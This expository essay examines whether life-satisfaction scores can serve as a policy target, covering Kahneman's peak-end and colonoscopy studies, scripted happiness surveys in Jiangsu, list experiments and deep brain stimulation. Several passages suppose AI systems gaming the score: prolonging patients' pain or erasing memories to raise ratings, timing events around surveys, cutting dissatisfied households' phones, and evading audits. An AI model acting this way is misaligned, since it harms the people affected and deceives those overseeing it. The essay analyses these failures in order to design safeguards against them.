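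Defenders might instead count only sincere judgements, since nobody can make herself believe that her life is perfect just by wishing it. Plant replies with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't shake off the belief that his relationships are wrong, though he would like to. If only sincere beliefs count, his life is going badly, which seems the wrong result for a theory that is supposed to respect his own point of view. Sumner might say that the belief is not autonomous, because the man absorbed it from his family. That would deal with this case, but most people absorbed most of their standards from their families, so excluding all such standards would leave few judgements to count.

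People can't change their standards at will, so requiring sincerity removes the oddest consequence, that anyone can have a perfect life by deciding to. It does much less to block the campaign for a rosier view, because other people can change those standards gradually and the resulting beliefs may be sincere. Sumner's conditions rule out a campaign that relies on lies or manipulation, but they do not obviously rule out one that openly encourages gratitude and repeats true facts about how much worse things could be.

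Plant traces the problem to a question like one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is my life going well because I judge that it is, or do I judge that it is because it is going well? The life-satisfaction theory gives the first answer. On the second, the judgement is more like a person's belief about her own height, which can be right or wrong but does not affect her height. Plant prefers the second answer, and most users of the scores seem to need it too. They treat a 7 as a sign of how someone is doing, which only makes sense if how she is doing is separate from her judgement of it.

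His other main objection is that the theory leaves out too many creatures. Babies, many animals and some people with cognitive disabilities can't assess their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing could be good or bad for them. Sumner tried to include all sentient creatures by treating the ability to find one's life agreeable or disagreeable as enough, but Plant answers that a creature can feel pain without having any view of its life as a whole. Surveys raise a practical version of this problem, because a system that maximised reported satisfaction would have no reason to consider anyone who can't answer, except where their suffering upset someone who can.

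Plant says he is most sympathetic to hedonism, so his preference for measures of feeling is not surprising. He still recommends using life-satisfaction scores while researchers look for something better. His objections to the theory do not depend on hedonism being true.

### Checking for information and autonomy

If Sumner is right, a survey of wellbeing should count only informed and autonomous answers. Even checking whether answers are informed is difficult. An interviewer could give people relevant facts, such as the benefits they are entitled to or how people like them live elsewhere, and then ask the question again. But someone has to choose the facts, and no list is complete. Interviewers can't tell people about their partners' affairs, and asking how satisfied they would be if they found out relies on the kind of prediction that people often get wrong.

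A researcher could give the facts to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' average ratings. A lower average among the informed half might mean that people had been satisfied only because they didn't know the facts. It might also be a context effect, since Gallup's political questions lowered people's ratings without giving them new information. Asking again a month later, without repeating the facts, would help distinguish these explanations, because a context effect should have worn off by then. But the comparison would only describe the group, so it wouldn't show which people's ratings to discount.

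Autonomy is harder to check, because it depends on how a person came to her judgement, and people who have been skilfully manipulated don't know it. An extra survey question can't detect the manipulation, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. There is hardly any such evidence for the influence of a culture or a family, but an AI system's messages can be stored, and an independent auditor could read what it told people in the months before the survey. The auditor would still need a rule for telling manipulation from ordinary advice, and Sumner's appeal to what is normal is not precise enough to supply one.

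A cruder check is to record people's hopes along with their satisfaction. This could be done with Nilsson and colleagues' question about the level people would like to reach and with questions about plans to study, move or change jobs. If satisfaction rises while hopes fall and circumstances stay the same, a lower standard is the likely cause. An optimizer that knew about the check could get round it, for example by teaching people to state high hopes that they don't act on. Records of what people applied for would be harder to manipulate in this way.

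## Remembered pain in the colonoscopy trials

Even if nobody has tampered with a person's hopes, she has to judge her life from memory. She can't add up how each hour of the past year felt, so the judgement q depends on which moments she recalls and how much weight she gives each one. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators found that people can give a few moments so much weight, and the length of an experience so little, that they choose more pain over less.

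### Two trials in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students at the University of California to put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which is still unpleasant, though most students found it clearly less so. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

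Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. It included all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of pain, so anyone trying to minimize their pain would have chosen the short one. In a second group, 24 of 37 people (65%) also chose the long trial.

The first group also turned a dial during the trials to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 in the extra 30 seconds of the long trial. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, 6 chose the short trial and 5 chose the long one.

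Afterwards, most students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and many thought that its coldest moment had been less cold. Seventeen correctly remembered that it had lasted longer, but this hardly influenced the choice. Kahneman and his co-authors called the choice a mistake and doubted that any student would have kept his hand in the tub if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They did not test this, but no student mentioned an advantage of the long trial that might have made the extra pain worthwhile.

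### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past experience roughly by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end (the peak-end rule), and that the length of the experience has little effect on the judgement (duration neglect).

Suppose a patient rates her pain from 0 to 10 once a minute and reports 2, 4 and 8. Her total is 14. Her worst reading is also her last, so her peak-end average is (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8. A second patient has the same three minutes followed by two milder ones, and reports 2, 4, 8, 4 and 1. Her total is 19, but her peak-end average is (8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5. The second patient suffered everything the first did and more, yet the peak-end rule predicts that she will remember the procedure as much less painful.

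People make the same kind of judgement about others. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants read series of discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly given every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found a similar pattern when people watched short films, some pleasant (penguins at play) and some horrible (an amputation). Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other, but the length made no difference to how people rated the film afterwards.

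These judgements break a principle that Fredrickson and Kahneman call temporal monotonicity, which holds that more moments of misery should make an experience worse and more moments of pleasure should make it better. Adding up the moments satisfies this principle, since it makes nine painful injections worse than seven by the pain of two injections.

### A randomised trial with 682 patients

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the rectum to look for disease in the bowel, let researchers test the theory on pain that patients would have had anyway. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a trial of 682 outpatients in Ontario, who rated their pain every minute. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than the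 rest of the examination. The staff learned which group a patient was in only at the final stage of the procedure, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then.

| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 345 | 337 |
| Duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
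| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The peak-end rule predicts the difference in remembered discomfort well. The average of worst and final pain was 5.3 for the usual ending and 4.85 for the extended one. This gap of 0.45 is close to the 0.5 difference in patients' ratings of the whole procedure, while average pain differed by only 0.2. Across individual patients, though, remembered discomfort was more closely related to average pain (a correlation of 0.56) than to the worst moment (0.44) or the last few minutes (0.33). It was almost unrelated to how long the procedure took (0.10).

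The extended ending added less than a minute on average, and the patients who received it reported slightly less pain earlier in the procedure, probably by chance. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 97 for them and 99 for the others. The trial is therefore good evidence that a gentler ending reduces remembered pain, but the claim that this ending also adds pain rests on the design, in which the extra time was added to an otherwise identical procedure.

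The effect on behaviour is less certain. Over about five years, 53% of the patients with the extended ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the extended ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. The increase was concentrated among patients who had few other reasons to return, of whom 43% came back after the extended ending and 32% came back without it.

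If the effect is real, the extended ending probably benefits patients despite the extra minute of mild discomfort, because colonoscopy can find cancer early and memories of the first one keep some people from having a second. But Kahneman's cold-water paper had already described a problem with consent. Few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain whose only purpose is a better memory, yet most who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one again. Experience would normally make that choice better informed, but here it also causes the error. Patients in the trial gave written consent to the study, but nobody told them which ending they were getting.

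### Holidays, gifts and ordinary months

A colonoscopy lasts about half an hour and has an obvious end. The period someone considers when rating her life is longer and has no obvious end, so the peak-end rule may not apply to life ratings.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results on how people look back on experiences such as a working day. Peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with the later judgement, but the average of all the moments predicted it about as well. Duration had essentially no correlation with it. People who have had a good week usually have a good best moment and a good last moment too, so a high correlation doesn't show that they have forgotten the rest. To find out, researchers have to check whether the peak and the end still predict the judgement among people with the same average.

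In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared people's momentary happiness with their later ratings of how happy they generally felt. For four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland, about four fifths of them women, reported several times a day how happy they felt. They then rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". The average of the momentary reports explained 45.7% of the variation in these ratings. Adding each person's best moment and last moment raised this to 48.1%. Memory was therefore slightly biased towards peaks and ends but mostly followed how people had felt.

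The wording of the question mattered. When people estimated their own average answer over the four weeks, adding the best and last moments improved the prediction only from 54.9% to 55.1%. A more precise question may therefore remove much of the bias, though the results were mixed. Answers to "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" were less closely related to the momentary reports than answers about life in general were. People also remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than they had reported at the time.

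The effect of the last moment could also be a context effect rather than a feature of memory. In everyday life, the period ends shortly before the final questionnaire, so someone who felt cheerful at the last prompt may still have been cheerful when she filled it in. This is less of a problem in the colonoscopy trials, because patients gave their ratings after the procedure was over and the sedatives had worn off.

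Evidence on holidays is limited. One study of holidaymakers supported the rule, but Scharbert and colleagues note that it had fewer than 80 participants and did not control for their average happiness. An earlier study by Simon Kemp, Christopher Burt and Laura Furneaux (2008) followed people through a holiday and found that the rule was not an especially good predictor of how happy they remembered being. Their happiness on the most memorable or unusual day was a better predictor. Small pleasures seem to follow the rule even less. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah, 2019) describes three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule implies that a very desirable gift followed by a lesser one should please people less than the very desirable gift alone. The experiments found no such effect at any age.

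### Judging a whole life

People also seem to neglect duration when they judge complete lives. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked participants to rate lives described in short passages. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly higher than the same life with some additional, mildly pleasant years. The psychologists called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. They named the opposite result after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived Soviet labour camps. Participants rated a terrible life higher if it had some additional years that were bad but less so. Adding the milder years in the middle of the life had a weaker effect than adding them at the end.

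These participants had just read how long each life was, so their ratings, which did not depend on forgetting, are harder to dismiss than the students' choice, which was accompanied by false beliefs about which trial had hurt more. Some people may think that a life is like a story, and that its ending affects what the earlier parts meant. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* reports that even events after a person's death can change how others rate the life. It would be strange to explain that by what the person experienced. On the other hand, participants were rating strangers' lives from a few sentences, and someone who actually faces ten more mildly pleasant years may well want them.

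The rating of a whole life would be a dangerous target, because a system that maximised it would have a reason to let happy people die at their best moment. The WELLBY is better in this respect because it counts each year separately. A further year at 6 adds to the total even if earlier years were at 9, provided that 6 is better than being dead. Duration neglect could still affect the answer a person gives for each year.

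### The experiencing self and the remembering self

Kahneman described the conflict as one between two selves. The experiencing self lives through each moment and could answer "Does it hurt now?" The remembering self looks back, answers "How was it, on the whole?" and decides what to do next. Experienced wellbeing is how the experiencing self feels from moment to moment, while a life-satisfaction score comes from the remembering self.

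The argument for the experiencing self is that pain is bad while it lasts, whether or not anyone remembers it. A minute of pain rated 4 is no better because a milder minute follows it. The remembering self is also unreliable, since the students misreported which trial had been more uncomfortable. Their choice would have been reasonable if they had wanted a favourable memory and been willing to accept 30 more seconds of pain to get it. But Kahneman and his co-authors concluded that the students had trusted their memories, as people usually do.

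Defenders of the remembering self can reply that memories last much longer than most experiences and that people care about them. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman asked readers to imagine that all their photographs and memories of a holiday would disappear when it ended. He found that this made the holiday much less attractive to people, and some said they would not go. Memories also affect later decisions, as they did for the colonoscopy patients. And if a government ought to respect people's own verdicts on their lives, as the democratic argument for life satisfaction holds, it has no obvious right to replace those verdicts with a sum of momentary feelings, which is not anyone's own verdict.

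Kahneman changed his mind about whether the remembering self should count. In the late 1990s he proposed a measure he called objective happiness, based only on a record of how good or bad each moment felt. By 2011 he thought an exclusive focus on experience was untenable, because people set themselves goals and care whether they reach them. He considered it equally wrong to look only at what people think about their lives, and settled on a hybrid view in which the experiencing and remembering selves both count. In a 2018 interview with the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, he said he had become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives more than they want to be happy.

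Kahneman's later, hybrid view supports life satisfaction as one aim of policy more strongly than his earlier view did. It doesn't make a score from the remembering self safe as the only aim, because the score can miss suffering that this view counts. He never proposed a rate at which a better memory makes up for a worse experience, so an official who accepts the hybrid view still has to find one.

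### Better memories of worse experiences

Suppose an AI system plans medical treatments, and its only reward is how patients rate them afterwards. One plan causes pain at level 6 for ten minutes and then stops. Another causes the same ten minutes of pain, then 50 more minutes in which it falls steadily from 6 to 1. The average of peak and final pain is 6 for the first plan and 3.5 for the second, so the system chooses the second. Total pain rises from 60 to 60 + 50 × 3.5 = 235, nearly four times as much. Kahneman and colleagues expected duration to matter again when an experience lasts much longer than people expect, so adding milder pain would eventually stop improving the ratings. A system with ratings from thousands of patients could find that point by trial and error.

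The system might also change patients' memory of pain without reducing the pain. Nearly nine in ten patients in the colonoscopy trial received midazolam, a sedative that can also prevent people from forming memories. On a questionnaire completed afterwards, a drug that made patients forget the pain would do as well as one that prevented it.

An assistant that organised someone's life could use the same weaknesses on a larger scale. It could schedule unpleasant jobs for the months after the annual survey and pleasant ones just before it, or arrange one spectacular day and neglect the rest. In the four-week study, among people with the same average and the same best moment, those whose last moment was happier by one standard deviation rated their general happiness about 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale. That is roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about two thirds of the difference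 the Treasury associates with having a job. The link may not be causal, and the question was about happiness rather than life satisfaction, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a good ending might raise reported life satisfaction.

Comparing people's behaviour with their scores helps to expose some other distortions, but not this one, because people also act on their memories. The students volunteered for the trial that contained more pain, and colonoscopy patients who ranked the procedure as the worst of the eight experiences were less likely to return than those who ranked it as the least bad (45% against 64%). A treatment could therefore become more painful and still produce higher scores and more willing patients.

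A better check is to record feelings as they happen, or soon afterwards, along with how long they last. Scharbert's participants each completed about 70 short questionnaires, which is too many for a national survey but feasible for a random subsample. In a cheaper method that Kahneman helped to develop, people divide the previous day into episodes and say how they felt during each. Interviewing people on dates the system can't predict would also help, because the system would have to make every week good to be sure that the week before the interview was. It could still aim at peaks, though. If someone remembers a wonderful month but the record shows one wonderful day and 29 dreary ones, whoever runs the system still has to decide how much weight to give her own judgment.

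## Scripted answers to a happiness survey near Nanjing

A woman with a perfect memory can still give a false number if a local official has told her which number to give. In the formula, d represents this kind of deliberate misstatement. Some of the clearest cases come from Jiangsu, a rich province on China's east coast. In 2009 its government was surveying residents by telephone to determine which places had become a "well-off society", the official phrase for a comfortable standard of living. Li Yuanchao, the province's former Communist Party secretary, had launched the surveys, and local leaders wanted good results.

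### Sixteen questions and their answers

Before the survey in Shiqiao, a town in Nanjing's Pukou district, village governments gave residents a booklet of sixteen questions with sample answers, according to the blogger Guo Yukuan's summary of a story in the Nanjing Morning News. The third question asked about family income in 2008, and the correct answer was "more than 8,000 yuan". The last asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was "between 90 and 100". Village officials promised 2,000 yuan to anyone who was selected for an interview and gave the right answers.

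On the day of the survey, many home telephones stopped working. People who called their own landlines from mobile phones heard a ringing tone while the phone in the house stayed silent. Some went to the telecommunications office to complain and found more than 100 others there with the same problem. Most of those affected were poor or had argued with the officials. Their service came back in the afternoon, just after the survey ended.

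Officials in Gaochun, a county about two hours' drive from Nanjing, handed out an answer sheet too. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results* includes a photograph and translation of it. Residents had to say that the county had reached the well-off standard, that their lives had improved since 2007, and that they were at least fairly satisfied with their housing, roads, safety, air and water. The sheet has no question about happiness. In a note at the end, the officials told residents to answer any other questions truthfully, such as those about their age or occupation.

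The same page includes a post by a blogger called Cainiao about a county in Jiangsu identified only as "HM". According to the post, every primary and middle school in the county closed on the day of the survey. The pupils' homework was to wait by the telephone, pick it up before their parents did and give the prepared answers. Two mayors were going to sit beside the people making the calls.

### How far to trust the reports

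Guo's account is second-hand, but it names the newspaper, which had sent a reporter to investigate. The Gaochun photograph supports it on one point, because the third question on both sheets is about income and has an answer of 8,000 yuan. The Gaochun sheet asks about income per head, and the Shiqiao booklet probably meant the same, since 8,000 yuan would have been very little for a whole family. Cainiao's story is much weaker evidence because it comes from one blogger who gives neither a newspaper source nor the full name of the place. Neither Guo nor China Digital Times reports that any officials were punished. Li had by then moved to Beijing to run the Party's Organization Department, which oversees senior appointments.

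Jiangsu also polled its cities and counties specifically about happiness. In Qidong, a city near Shanghai, 94.8% of respondents reported "complete happiness", the highest share in the province, and the local Party secretary boasted about it to China National Radio. The broadcaster reported that the city had forced villagers to lie, according to the Shine opinion column *Peasants bribed to be 'happy'*.

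The best-documented case is from another province and concerns safety. In 2016 an office in Ankang, in Shaanxi, sent parents a letter through their children's schools, listing four questions that government statisticians might ask them by telephone. It gave "safe" as the model answer to whether their neighbourhood was safe, and said that foreign investment in the area depended on their answers. An employee confirmed to Beijing Youth Daily (2016) that the office had sent the letter, but said the answers were only for reference. One resident had signed the letter without reading it properly, so the existence of a script doesn't prove that people followed it.

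### What the officials changed

The booklet directly changed d. If a resident who would have rated her happiness at 65 said 95 instead, her answer would rise by three points on a scale from 0 to 10, more than six times the effect that the Treasury associates with unemployment. British analysts who treated her answer as an accurate report of life satisfaction would value the increase at £39,000 a year.

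Rewarding people for the right answer is cheap because a survey questions only a sample. Paying 2,000 yuan to each of 100 people called in a town of 50,000 costs 200,000 yuan, or 4 yuan per resident, yet those 100 answers determine the whole town's score. The reward also discourages honesty, since a poor villager who told the truth would have given up 2,000 yuan, a quarter of the 8,000 yuan that the script gave as an adequate annual income. In HM, people had a different reason not to answer honestly, since a mayor might hear the answer and the interviewers knew which number they had dialled.

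Cutting off dissatisfied households' telephones raises the survey average without changing anyone's answer. The formula describes how one person arrives at a number, so it has no term for who gets asked. Suppose 800 households in a town would answer 7 and 200 would answer 4. The true average is (800 × 7 + 200 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 6.4. If the 200 dissatisfied households can't receive calls, the survey average is 7.0, even though every respondent tells the truth. That 0.6-point increase is as large as the effect of Gallup's political questions. Having pupils answer the phone combined this method with the script, because it replaced adults in the sample with children who had memorized the answers.

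The province took some sensible precautions, choosing people at random and having its own polling centre make the calls so that local officials did not control the interviews. Frey and Stutzer had warned that governments would manipulate a happiness indicator, but here junior officials manipulated one that their superiors were using to judge them. They could do this because they knew the questions and the date in advance. Keeping both secret would have made the scripts harder to write. Comparing the sample's incomes with census records might have revealed that poor households were missing, though not if the remaining respondents also lied about their incomes.

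An AI system that managed a town's services could do something similar without planning to deceive anyone. If it tried different maintenance schedules and kept those that were followed by higher scores, it might settle on one that interrupted dissatisfied people's phone service during the survey. An auditor looking for scripts or threats would miss this.

### Counting without confessing

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for saying something in public that differs from what one privately thinks, because of social or political pressure. In his account, a person's private view is more or less fixed at any given moment, but she can choose what to say in public. She weighs the discomfort of pretending against the harm that honesty might bring her. Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People had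 hidden their discontent, so they did not know how many others shared it.

Asking people whether they are afraid to answer honestly doesn't help much, because that question is sensitive too. In Ethiopia, people who believed the state had ordered a survey were less likely than others to say they feared speaking about politics.

A list experiment avoids the problem because no one has to state their own view of the sensitive matter. Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups of 500. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person says only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four statements plus "I support the president". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.8, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% of people support the president. If 80% say they support him when asked directly, about ten percentage points of that support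 are pretence.

The method protects people unless all five statements are true of them, or none is, because their total then reveals their answers. It also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four. Its greatest weakness is imprecision. If individual totals have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two groups of 500 has a standard error of √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063. The true level of support could then easily be anywhere from 58% to 82%, so this experiment could not show that anyone was pretending.

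Researchers could adapt the method to a life-satisfaction score, although it would be expensive. The average on a scale from 0 to 10 equals the share of people at 1 or above, plus the share at 2 or above, and so on up to 10. Ten list experiments, each with a statement such as "I would rate my life at 7 or more", would therefore estimate the true average. With a separate sample of 1,000 people for each, the standard error would be about 0.2 points. That is precise enough to expose a three-point lie like the one in the Shiqiao example, but not to detect a bias of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which could change a spending decision.

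### Support for leaders in Russia, China and Africa

Political scientists have mostly used these methods to study governments' popularity. Tannenberg (2017), in *The Autocratic Trust Bias*, cites two Russian examples. Frye and colleagues (2017) used several list experiments to estimate that direct questions overstated Vladimir Putin's approval by a little under ten percentage points. Kalinin (2014) estimated that direct questions overstated electoral support for him by about 20 points. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin's ratings largely reflected what Russians thought, while Tannenberg stresses that people did inflate their approval. These views are compatible, because a rating can be ten points too high and still represent a genuine majority. All of this research predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and honest answers have become more dangerous since then.

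Jiang and Yang (2016) compared survey answers from before and after a political purge in Shanghai. After the purge, answers to sensitive and harmless questions diverged, which they took as a sign that falsification had increased. This kind of comparison can show a change in falsification but not how much there was to begin with. Other survey experiments in China have found little sign that fear of the state affects people's answers.

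Tannenberg's own study covers up to 36 African countries and more than 80,000 people. It uses the Afrobarometer, a regular opinion poll whose interviewers introduce themselves as independent and, at the end, ask who the respondent thinks sent them. In one round, only 29% of respondents believed the interviewers were independent, while 56% thought the government had sent them. In Guinea in 2013, 56% of those who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of the others. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the gap was four percentage points.

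The suspicious half of the sample was not random, so these respondents may differ from the others in ways beyond those Tannenberg controls for. He also found that questions with no political content, such as how much people trust their neighbours, were not biased in the same way. That is encouraging for life satisfaction, which is normally no more political. But he notes a possible bias in the opposite direction on questions about economic hardship, because people who think an independent organisation is asking may connect it with foreign aid and exaggerate their difficulties in the hope of getting some. A government that rewarded poor results with extra money could make d negative.

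### Refusals as a sign of fear

List experiments need their own surveys, so some political scientists have looked for signs of fear in existing data. They built a self-censorship index from the World Values Survey, which has covered about 100 countries. The index is the rate at which people decline to answer questions about the government, democracy and human rights, minus the rate for three harmless questions. The subtraction is meant to correct for people who simply find surveys difficult. If 9% decline the political questions and 3% the harmless ones, the index is 0.06.

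Most authoritarian countries scored about the same as democracies on this index, although China's scores were consistently high. The index's inventors saw this as a reason to doubt that pretence is as widespread as people assume, because they expected frightened people to avoid dangerous questions. They acknowledged that the harshest governments don't allow such surveys.

A critic of the index replied that refusing to answer can be dangerous too, because a supporter of the government would have no reason to refuse. In the critic's model, a person's answer lies between her true opinion and the one the government wants, and fear moves it towards the government's. Suppose 1 is strong criticism, 5 is strong support and "don't know" counts as 3. If a woman's honest answer is 1, and she gives honesty a weight of 0.5 and fear a weight of f, she chooses the answer closest to (0.5 × 1 + f × 5) ÷ (0.5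 + f).

| Weight of fear (f) | Result of the formula | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | mild criticism |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | "don't know" |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | mild support |

As fear grows, refusals first become more common and then rarer, so a low index can mean either that people feel free to speak or that they are too frightened to stay silent. Like strong fear, Shiqiao's booklet would have reduced refusals, because everyone who followed it gave an answer. An index based on refusals would therefore not have detected the scripting.

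One of the three harmless questions in the index is about life satisfaction. Its inventors therefore assumed that people have no political reason to hide how satisfied they are, which seems reasonable for a survey in which no official has a stake. But the Jiangsu officials expected their superiors to judge them by the answers, so they gave residents such a reason. Neither the list experiments described here nor Tannenberg's study is about life satisfaction. The evidence on falsified satisfaction scores under pressure consists mostly of a few news reports and blog posts, and nobody knows how many residents followed their scripts.

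### Shading the answer without a threat

People misstate how they feel even when nobody threatens or pays them. For *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?* (2024), the economists Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia surveyed about 1,600 people online in 2023. They asked those in a relationship to imagine that it ended within a week and to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would feel on a typical day two months later. They also asked these people how they would answer if a survey asked them the same question then. The order of the two questions was random.

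The 466 people who imagined a breakup expected to report 0.57 points more happiness than they would feel. Almost half expected to overstate their happiness, and only 13% expected to understate it. The gap was 0.49 points for the death of a loved one. If the ends of the survey's scale match those of a scale from 0 to 10, these gaps equal about 0.95 and 0.8 points on the 0-to-10 scale. People who had been through a breakup in the previous six months gave similar answers about what they had felt and what they would have said. The economists found no overall misreporting for good events, which were a promotion or a dream job.

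Asking people both what they would feel and what they would say may lead them to invent a difference. Because the order of the questions was random, the economists could also compare the first answers of people asked about feeling first with those of people asked about saying first. The gap for breakups was 0.73 in this comparison, so it didn't depend on the same people answering both questions.

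To test whether people can predict their own dishonesty, the economists asked 202 other people to toss a coin ten times and paid them ten cents for each head they reported. They reported an average of 5.59 heads, when honest reports should average about 5. Another 212 people, asked only what they would have reported, gave an average of 5.57. The match is impressive, but exaggerating for a few cents may not resemble hiding grief. The main surveys asked about happiness on a typical day, so the economists' view that the problem extends to life satisfaction still needs a direct test.

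If people do hide unhappiness this way, they are less resilient than they appear. Those who had recently been through a breakup reported being 1.44 points happier than other respondents expected to be after one. Researchers usually explain such gaps by saying that people underestimate how well they will cope. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that misreporting could account for about 40% of the gap after a breakup and 22% after a death. Life-satisfaction scores may overstate recovery from other misfortunes for the same reason.

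The Treasury's method would then undervalue help for people in trouble. Suppose a bereavement service improves its clients' lives by 0.5 points and also teaches them to admit how bad they feel, which removes 0.8 points of overstatement. Their average score falls by 0.3, and evaluators conclude that the service did harm. A service that only taught people to hide their unhappiness would be rated well. Letting people answer privately instead of to an interviewer might help a little, since people report slightly more happiness in personal interviews than on questionnaires. It wouldn't help with people who can't admit even to themselves that they are unhappy, because they would give the same answer in private.

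## Brain stimulation and drugs that raise reported mood

Some medical treatments change how people feel, rather than only what they tell an interviewer. The fastest of these is deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and run wires under the skin to a battery near the collarbone, which sends steady electrical pulses to the brain. By 2011 more than 35,000 people had had the operation, nearly all for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Doctors have also tried it on a much smaller number of people with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and in some of them changing the voltage raises reported happiness within minutes.

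### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

*How Happy Is Too Happy* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. His symptoms had improved after surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain involved in reward and motivation. When the battery needed replacing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one. The science writer Lone Frank reports his answers in the Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness*.

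| Setting | Reported happiness | Reported anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts (the setting they chose) | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control, and his anxiety came back. The two men settled on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer. The next day, before going home, the patient asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

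Synofzik refused, telling the patient that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their mood to move both ways so that they can enjoy good events. Synofzik and colleagues add in the paper that doctors have no duty to exceed established therapeutic levels because a patient wants it, just as patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker. They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people, but they had practical objections. Nobody had shown that it would benefit healthy people, it could do severe harm, and it cost about $20,000 for the device and $50,000 to $100,000 for the surgery and hospital care. A small change in the settings can also turn a healthy good mood into mania, so they wanted doctors to judge each setting by its effects on the patient's life.

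The patient gave in, but he soon stopped coming to check-ups and his doctors lost track of him.

Frank isn't persuaded by the pacemaker comparison, because few people know how to regulate a heartbeat but everyone is an expert on their own mood. This resembles the democratic argument for life satisfaction. Someone who thinks people's own verdicts settle how well they are doing will find it hard to explain why this man shouldn't control the voltage. One possible reason is that he had felt 4 volts for only a few minutes, which is little evidence of how several weeks of it would affect him.

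The Treasury's method would have supported him. Going from 2 to 4 volts raised his rating by 7 points on a scale with nine steps, or about 7.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If his life satisfaction had risen that much for a year, the gain would have been worth about £101,000, enough to pay for the device and the operation. The evidence for such a rise is weak, because the ratings come from one man in one session, with no dummy setting for comparison, and they measure how he felt at that moment. A few minutes of euphoria belong in c, the context term. But people in Benjamin and colleagues' survey gave their usual feelings more weight than anything else when they judged their lives, so euphoria that lasted for months would probably raise q as well.

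His request was not unusual. Seven of the 18 patients interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* had become hypomanic (mildly manic) for about two days after a change of settings, usually to a higher voltage. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much. A patient in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* compared the current coming on to suddenly being very much in love. Another became happier and less anxious but also more indifferent, and thought, "What do I care?" Haq, Foote and colleagues describe a young woman who had a full manic episode after treatment in the same part of the brain.

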